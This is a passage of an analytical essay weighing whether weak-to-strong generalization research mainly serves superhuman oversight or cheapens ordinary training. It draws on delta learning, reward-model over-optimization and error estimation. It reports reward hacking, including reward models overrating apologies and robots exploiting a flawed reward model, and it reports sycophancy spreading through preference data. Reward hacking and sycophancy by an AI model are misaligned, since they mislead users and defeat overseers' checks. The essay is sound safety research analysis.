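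For the 7-billion-parameter version, scores rose on 11 of 17 benchmarks and fell on the other six, for an average gain of about two points. The score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 57.6 to 62.7, and on a programming benchmark from 67.8 to 75.1. MATH fell from 94.4 to 92.4 and IFEval from 77.9 to 75.9. These figures compare the model before and after the preference stage, so they don't show how the model would have scored with different preference data.

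This is delta learning but not weak-to-strong generalization, at least for the 7-billion-parameter student, because a larger and generally stronger model wrote the preferred answers. Olmo 3 took from the earlier paper the idea that a model can learn from the contrast between two answers even when it no longer improves by imitating the better one. The team also chose this approach because Tülu's method needs answers from a varied pool of models, and few open reasoning models existed. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without lengthy reasoning, they combined delta pairs with pairs scored by a language model and found that the two kinds together worked better than either alone.

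### Learning the style instead of the quality

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from single pairs of models. They took the preference dataset for a small earlier Olmo model, in which a language model had ranked answers from many models, and regenerated the answers with one pair at a time. The original data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. They also trained six other student models on answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Three got worse, and the others stayed about the same or gained far less than they did from the original data.

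Their explanation is that the student can tell the two models apart by style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. For a feature like this, the accuracy of guessing the preferred answer from the feature alone is

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |share in preferred answers − share in rejected answers|

which here is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. A student can satisfy much of the training objective by writing more bullet points. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the same two models write all of them. Averages can also hide the problem. If the larger model prefers bullet points in mathematics and the smaller one prefers them equally strongly in programming, bullet points are uninformative overall but still 75% accurate within each subject.

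This is a new form of imitable error, because the student learns a pattern that correlates with the label but is unrelated to quality. With a larger pool of models, the same model's answer is sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, so style predicts the label less well. For most students tested, adding more models without a judge recovered part of the loss.

Geng and colleagues had tested their recipe on a second student, an earlier 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, where it also matched the model's original preference data. The two groups used different students and mostly different pairs, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. A fixed pair may also have effects that capability benchmarks miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), whose tests include Qwen3-32B paired with Qwen3-0.6B, reports that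 a tendency to agree with users can spread through neutral preference data.

### What becomes cheaper

The evidence is strongest for saving money on generated data. Bansal and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both found that weak data worked at least as well as a more expensive alternative in their main tests, though the results of Curci and colleagues suggest that the saving from single pairs is less dependable. The savings may matter more to a university than to a large company. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about $2.75 million of computing. The $10,000 that Geng and colleagues saved on GPT-4o's scores is less than 0.4% of that.

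These methods did not reduce the number of human labels. Tülu 3's preference scores already came from GPT-4o, so delta learning replaced a machine judge with a rule about model size. Bansal and colleagues needed the answer key for their most consistent results. Wen and colleagues provide better evidence of needing fewer human labels. They trained a reward model without any, and it produced an assistant about as good as one trained with human labels.

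Weak supervision would matter most for capabilities if it let developers train models on tasks that nobody could grade before, but this use has the least evidence. The closest example is the final stage of Olmo 3's training, reinforcement learning. Programs check the model's answers where they can, and a language model scores open-ended chat, which has no answer key. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 50.6 to 52.1 during this stage. But the stage also covered mathematics, programming and instruction following, so the gain can't be credited to chat scoring alone. Training on a model's judgements also predates weak-to-strong research. Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on AI feedback, dates from 2022.

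### Would developers have found these methods anyway?

A defender of weak-to-strong research can reply that developers would have found these methods anyway. If so, the research contributed little to the capability gains the methods produced.

The history mostly supports this reply for sampling from cheaper models. The underlying procedure appeared in 2022, and Bansal and colleagues developed their version by asking how to use a fixed amount of computation. Any company that pays for training data has a reason to ask the same question. Olmo 3's developers were also solving a practical problem, and they present preference tuning as a way to make models more capable.

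It is harder to judge whether weak-to-strong research influenced delta learning. Geng and colleagues started from an odd result of their own and two papers from 2024. One had trained models to prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers. The other had aligned a large model using the changes that alignment training had made in a small one, which is a weak-to-strong problem. Geng and colleagues also present their work as another approach to supervising models beyond human ability, and suggest that preferences between human-level answers might one day help train superhuman models. So weak-to-strong research probably had some influence. But their citation of the OpenAI paper shows only that they knew of it, and they might have run the same experiments without it.

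There is also reason to doubt that discovery was inevitable, because both groups describe a widespread belief that a model needs data at least as good as its own output. Such a belief can stop people from trying cheap experiments for years, and a prominent result in which students outperformed their teachers could have weakened it. Even if someone would have found the methods eventually, finding them a year earlier is still a capability externality.

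Dated records from developers would be better evidence than citations. The reply would gain support if companies had been training on weaker models' output before December 2023, or if several groups had developed delta learning independently. It would lose support if developers said they tried weak data because of the OpenAI results. A released model trained with the confidence loss, or with a chain of ever larger student models, would also count against the reply, since those techniques are more closely tied to the OpenAI experiments. The two methods described here and Olmo 3's preference stage use neither technique.

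This reply weakens the case for weak-to-strong research under the test that Burns and colleagues set themselves. If the useful methods came from elsewhere, their usefulness is not evidence that the research is on the right track. The reward model trained without human labels is a better candidate for such evidence, because Burns and Leike helped develop the method behind it, but that method uses no weak supervisor.

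## Which results would help supervise superhuman systems without making ordinary training cheaper

A result is specific to superhuman supervision if it matters when nobody can get correct labels and the student can imitate the supervisor's errors, but adds little when a developer can buy correct labels. A method that helps in both situations may still be worth having, but it also makes ordinary training cheaper, as the sceptic claims.

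Suppose a correct label costs $10. If a better way of training on weak labels improves a student as much as 5,000 correct labels would, it saves the developer up to $50,000. A way to estimate the student's accuracy without correct labels saves only about $4,000, because the developer could measure that accuracy to within about 5 percentage points with 400 correct labels, however large the model is. But a person supervising a superhuman system can't buy those labels at any price, so the estimate might be the only sign that training has gone wrong.

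| Result | No correct labels, imitable errors | Correct labels for sale | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Reduces copying in some settings, but failed when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer | Gets more out of cheap, noisy labels | No |
| Chain of intermediate models | Helps if each model can correct the one before it; otherwise errors travel up the chain | Stretches existing labels further, like other self-training | No |
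| Easy-to-hard training | Avoids examples that people misjudge, but can't separate truth from human opinion | Lets a developer buy easy labels in place of expensive hard ones | No |
| Tests of error structure | Show which kinds of supervisor error a student copies | Add little, since the developer can measure the student's accuracy directly | Yes |
| Conditions for failure | Tell people when not to rely on their own labels | Save some wasted training runs | Mostly |
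| Estimates of error without correct labels | May be the only check on the student | Replace a few hundred test labels, but can also help select training data | Partly |
| Robustness of a reward model to optimization | Determines whether the student's judgements can guide further training | Useful to anyone who trains with RLHF | Tests mostly, remedies no |

The confidence loss, the chain and easy-to-hard training fail this test because they get more out of labels that a developer can already buy. I judge them by the kind of benefit they offer, even if it is small. The confidence loss may have little commercial value, since Mallen and Belrose found it of little use on a fixed label budget.

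A theorem about when weak-to-strong training fails, such as when the supervisor is wrong on most examples of a class, mainly helps people who have no correct labels, since anyone else would notice the problem on a small test set. A theorem about when it succeeds may interest every developer. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a simple model that fits a linear function to randomly generated features. They prove that a student can have a better scaling law than its supervisor, meaning its error falls faster as the training data grow. For example, halving the error might take four times as many examples for the student and 16 times as many for the supervisor. In some cases the student's error falls at the best rate any method can guarantee, even though the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all.

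Wu and colleagues compare the student with its supervisor. To judge whether the saving is as large as it sounds, a developer would want to compare the student with an identical model trained directly on the supervisor's correct labels.

### Estimating error without correct labels

Burns and colleagues ask, as an open question, whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's error without labels. They also suggest signs of good generalization to look for without an answer key. The student should disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, its answers should be consistent, and eliciting them shouldn't require changing the model much. These signs aren't enough by themselves, since a student can be consistent about a misconception.

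In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) instead compare the two models' internal features. They treat fine-tuning as learning a linear function on top of fixed features, and concentrate on the principal features, roughly those that a sample of reasonable size captures reliably. In their theory, a student falls short of its strong ceiling because of the supervisor's errors in directions that the student's principal features cover and the supervisor's don't. The student would have learned those directions properly from correct labels, but when trained on weak labels it learns the supervisor's mistakes there.

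A two-dimensional example shows why the features alone are informative. Suppose the correct labels are an arrow of length 1 in a direction the student represents, and the supervisor represents only a direction 45 degrees away. The supervisor's best labels are the arrow's projection onto its direction, with a squared error of 0.5. When the student fits those labels, it keeps only the part along its own direction, and its squared error is 0.25. If the angle were 60 degrees, the supervisor's error would be 0.75 and the student's about 0.56. Anyone with both sets of features could measure the angle without labels.

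With real models, the exact shortfall also depends on where the correct labels lie. Xue and colleagues leave the labels out and measure only the overlap between the two regions. They report that this measure correlates strongly with weak-to-strong performance across eight datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 large language models.

This is useful for choosing between supervisors or students, but it predicts trends rather than a particular student's accuracy. It also estimates the distance from the strong ceiling, which may be low. The larger obstacle is that it requires the supervisor's internal features, which nobody can extract from a human reviewer. A model trained to imitate the reviewer could perhaps substitute, if its features resembled the reviewer's way of thinking closely enough.

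*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses only judgements that people can give, in the form of complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it isn't a heart condition. Similarly, each specialist can rule out an option on a multiple-choice test.

Suppose every question has K options and the specialists rule out each wrong option equally often. A model that gets a question wrong then picks the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1). Rearranging gives

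accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option

With four options, a model that picks the option ruled out by a complementary label on 10% of questions has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. This estimate is noisier than one from correct labels, so at 70% accuracy it takes nearly four times as many complementary labels to get the same precision.

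The formula relies on an assumption about which options people rule out, and a shared misconception can break it. If the specialists share a misconception and the model has learned to give the answer that looks right to them, they will never rule out that answer. The model will then never pick a ruled-out option, and the formula will give an accuracy of 100%. Errors that a model can learn to imitate therefore make the formula overestimate accuracy, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. The method works best when different people have different blind spots and someone can recognize each of the model's mistakes. The labels can also train models, so the method saves money wherever having a specialist rule out an option costs less than getting a full answer.

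Some methods estimate which labels are wrong, not just how many. The filter in *Trust Functions* is a small neural network trained on examples with correct labels. It uses the weak supervisor's internal representation of a question and answer to predict whether the answer is right. The student then trains only on the weak labels that the filter scores highest. The result is "near-lossless", according to the paper's subtitle. If that holds up on other tasks, many developers will want the filter.

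The classifier that Lang and colleagues trained to predict whether the student knows an answer has similar uses. They consider it crucial that the classifier generalizes to novel and complex tasks, but it failed to do so on mathematics. Estimating how many labels are wrong is mainly useful as a warning, but identifying the wrong ones also helps clean a dataset, so error estimation is only partly specific to superhuman supervision.

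### Whether a reward model survives optimization

PGR measures accuracy on a fixed set of examples, which is an easy test for a reward model. Training an assistant to score well with a reward model shifts the assistant's answers towards whatever the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues left out this stage and took the reward model's accuracy as the goal. They say later work should check whether a reward model with a high PGR still works when another model trains against it.

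The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual failure, over-optimization. The reward model's score keeps rising during training, but actual quality, as judged by people or separate tests, eventually falls.

An accurate reward model can cause this. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an apology, and the reward model ranks any apology above every other answer, however bad it is. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the flaw lowers the reward model's test accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the assistant then writes 1,000 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that at least one contains an apology is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The flaw therefore determines which answer is kept for most prompts.

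*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. The paper finds that the internal states of the model being trained help detect over-optimization, and proposes feeding them to the reward model so that it can adapt during training.

*CriticHack* (2026) covers robots trained with Robometer, a reward model that evaluates success from visual input. Robometer distinguished success from failure well on average, which hid a flaw. Optimizing against it could raise the success rate but also make the robot handle the wrong object more often.

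A reward model with better test scores may not be a better supervisor. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before they judge consistently beat those that answer directly on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when another model trains against them. By the same logic, a weak-to-strong method that raises a reward model's performance gap recovered (PGR) could worsen the assistant trained against it.

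These results are about reward models in general. The closest evidence from the weak-to-strong literature comes from the assistant that Anthropic trained with ICM's labels, but another Anthropic reward model evaluated it and might have had some of the same flaws.

A more direct experiment would train one reward model on weak labels and another on just enough correct labels to make the two models equally accurate. Researchers would then train an assistant against each reward model, using correct labels to check both assistants throughout training. If the assistant trained against the weak-label reward model got worse sooner, the errors that models can learn to imitate from weak labels would do harm that PGR doesn't measure.

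Comparing the sources of a reward model's flaws would mostly help with superhuman supervision. A developer who can get correct labels for the answers an assistant writes during training can repair the reward model as flaws appear, so their source matters less. A remedy for the flaws would also help ordinary training, because every company that uses RLHF would like to make fewer repairs.

### A model of the problem or a technique

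The case for calling this research alignment work begins with the lack of accurate labels for human values. Developers have to judge whether an AI system's plan would be good for people, and those judgements are sometimes wrong. A good account of how to learn from such judgements would be relevant to alignment, whatever its commercial uses. It might still not solve alignment. For instance, a system could learn to judge correctly what people value but not act on that judgement.

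Part of the dispute comes from the term "weak-to-strong generalization," which has two meanings. It can mean an experimental model of the supervision problem, in which a small network stands in for a human supervisor. Researchers use this model to compare ways of supervising, including ones that don't involve noisy labels. The term can also mean a technique for aligning superhuman systems, like debate or AI-assisted review.

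"Weak-to-strong generalization" is a vague name for a technique because it doesn't specify who provides the labels, on which examples, or how the student trains on them. Writers who propose combining it with another method sometimes mean little more than that they hope a capable model will generalize well from imperfect labels. When they do fill in the details, they usually describe something like a confidence loss or a filter, to which the charge of label-efficient learning applies.

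The charge that weak-to-strong research is label-efficient learning under another name matters less if the experiments are meant to model the problem of supervising superhuman systems. Training the students by ordinary fine-tuning would not be a reason to dismiss a study of which supervisor errors they copy. The fair criticism would be that small networks are poor stand-ins for human supervisors. The results that do best in the table, on error structure and failure, are findings about how the experimental setup behaves rather than techniques.

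Eventually, the weak supervisor has to be a person. Developers may benefit from data generated by a small model they trust, but a method tested only with small networks as supervisors is unfinished as an alignment technique.

### How much capability gain is acceptable

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika advise safety researchers to avoid capability externalities where they can. Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by getting more answers right, by stating its uncertainty more accurately (calibration), or by reporting what it believes (honesty). Getting more answers right is a general capability, so they advise working on calibration and honesty.

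Most weak-to-strong methods fail this standard because they aim to raise the student's accuracy. Estimating the student's error fits it better because it is closer to calibration. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend reporting effects on both safety and general capabilities. A weak-to-strong paper could do this by reporting the performance gap recovered (PGR) along with the number of correct labels the method replaces when such labels are available.

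Some researchers have answered the objection that studying long-term safety problems requires safety researchers to advance capabilities. They argue that there are already plenty of neglected safety problems to work on, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, is more tolerant of safety research that also advances capabilities. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argues that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has built the basic solutions. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so he expects them to add little to capabilities. He guesses, with little confidence, that his own work in those years accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few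 days closer. He also thinks that holding back useful methods can backfire, because people then underestimate what models can do and progress is more abrupt later.

ChatGPT, released about two months before the post, is the obvious counterexample. It used RLHF and set off intense competition between technology companies. Christiano answers that fine-tuning on good conversations would have had nearly the same effect, and that ChatGPT's impact came mostly from its chat format and ease of use. Even if he is right, the episode shows how hard it is to predict which improvement will matter commercially.

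The two positions differ mainly on how large the side effects are and on whether safety researchers can wait. They agree that a connection with safety isn't enough to justify a project. Christiano rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and wants researchers to explain which important failure each project addresses. One kind of project he endorses is training models to answer correctly where human overseers can't easily judge, for instance by studying how models generalize from areas where feedback exists. That description, written almost eleven months before the OpenAI paper appeared, fits easy-to-hard training well, even though that method fails the specificity test.

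### What a correlation with capability can show

Ren and colleagues replace such arguments with a measurement. Their general capability score accounts for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They correlate this score with a safety benchmark to measure how similarly the two rank the models, and they count a correlation below 40% as low.

The two oversight datasets, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations far above that line. Their scores also correlated with the amount of computation used in training, at 77.2% and 91.6% respectively, so a company could report better "oversight" scores just by training a bigger model. By contrast, several bias benchmarks had low correlations, and sycophancy got worse as chat models became more capable.

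This is good evidence about benchmarks, but it can't show whether a method helps safety. Suppose two teams start from the same model and both raise its QuALITY score from 60 to 70, one with thousands of correct labels and the other with only weak labels. QuALITY's correlation with capability is the same for both, so the correlation can't show which team has learned something useful for supervising a superhuman model. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

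Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If ten models rank in the same order on capability and on a safety test, the correlation is 100%, even if the best and worst differ by only one point on the safety test. A company can't gain much by advertising a score that barely differs between models. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, asked about this distinction between correlation and slope.

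One defence of weak-to-strong research is that PGR holds the strong model constant. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep controlling for capability, because early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that did so and later work drifted away from them. They prefer measures that exclude capability by design, such as calibration.

The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. Root mean squared calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, has a correlation of 20.1%. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a calibration error of zero, and so does a model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better, so the Brier score makes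 the more capable model look better calibrated even though both are perfectly calibrated.

Researchers could score error estimates by the gap between a student's estimated and actual accuracy. A more capable student wouldn't automatically do better on this measure. If imitation saliency is as serious as Burns and colleagues fear, more capable students might even copy their supervisors more, just as sycophancy gets worse with capability. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on such problems, which making models larger won't solve.

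### Tasks that are hard to grade are valuable too

The specificity test has a weakness, because its second condition covers only tasks for which correct labels are for sale. Companies would also pay a great deal for good performance on tasks without such labels, such as writing a ten-year business strategy or a research plan that will take years to produce results, which nobody can grade quickly. A company that could train a model well on these tasks would have an advantage its competitors couldn't get by buying labels. A method that helps only where correct labels don't exist could therefore speed up AI more than one that saves money on ordinary tasks.

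A serious problem with any result that improves the student is that it can advance capabilities as well as safety. A reward model that stayed accurate under optimization on tasks beyond human judgement would be one of the most valuable safety results in the table. It would also let a developer use reinforcement learning on those tasks, which may be the table's largest capability gain. In the extreme case, a method that always generalized correctly from weak labels would both solve alignment and produce a superintelligence.

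Error estimates raise the same problem to a lesser degree. If an estimate is good enough to rank 50 saved versions of a student model, a developer can use it to pick the best one and perhaps to train the next.

The objection is weaker against results about failure. Discovering that students copy a certain kind of reviewer error doesn't by itself make any model write better code. Developers learn what they need to fix, and a fix would be worth money, but someone still has to find one.

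Knowing that classifiers copy their labelers' errors can prevent a bad decision. Suppose a company has its engineers mark programs as safe or unsafe, trains a classifier on their labels, and plans to run any code the classifier approves. The engineers mislabel 5% of the programs, always because of the same subtle flaw. If the classifier has copied them exactly, it will agree with them on every test program and look perfect. Evidence from ordinary tasks that classifiers copy this kind of error would give the company a reason not to run the code, even if nobody could offer a better classifier. It would also counter a risk that Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss, that safety work makes people feel secure and release models earlier.

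Negative results may also carry over to superhuman systems better than positive ones. Pretraining leakage and low imitation saliency in current experiments probably make weak-to-strong generalization look easier than it will be. A method that fails in these experiments will therefore probably fail under harder conditions too, while success is only weak evidence that a method will work there.

This reasoning has limits. A failure may come from one poorly tuned method. For example, a noise-robust loss did nothing for the OpenAI team in 2023, but a different one worked in 2025. Small models may also fail where larger ones succeed. And a negative result protects people only if developers act on it, which is harder when a competitor is willing to ignore it.

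Burns and colleagues' warning about plain RLHF, based on their reward modeling results, is an example. Developers gained no new capability from it, but they learned which part of their training they would eventually have to replace.
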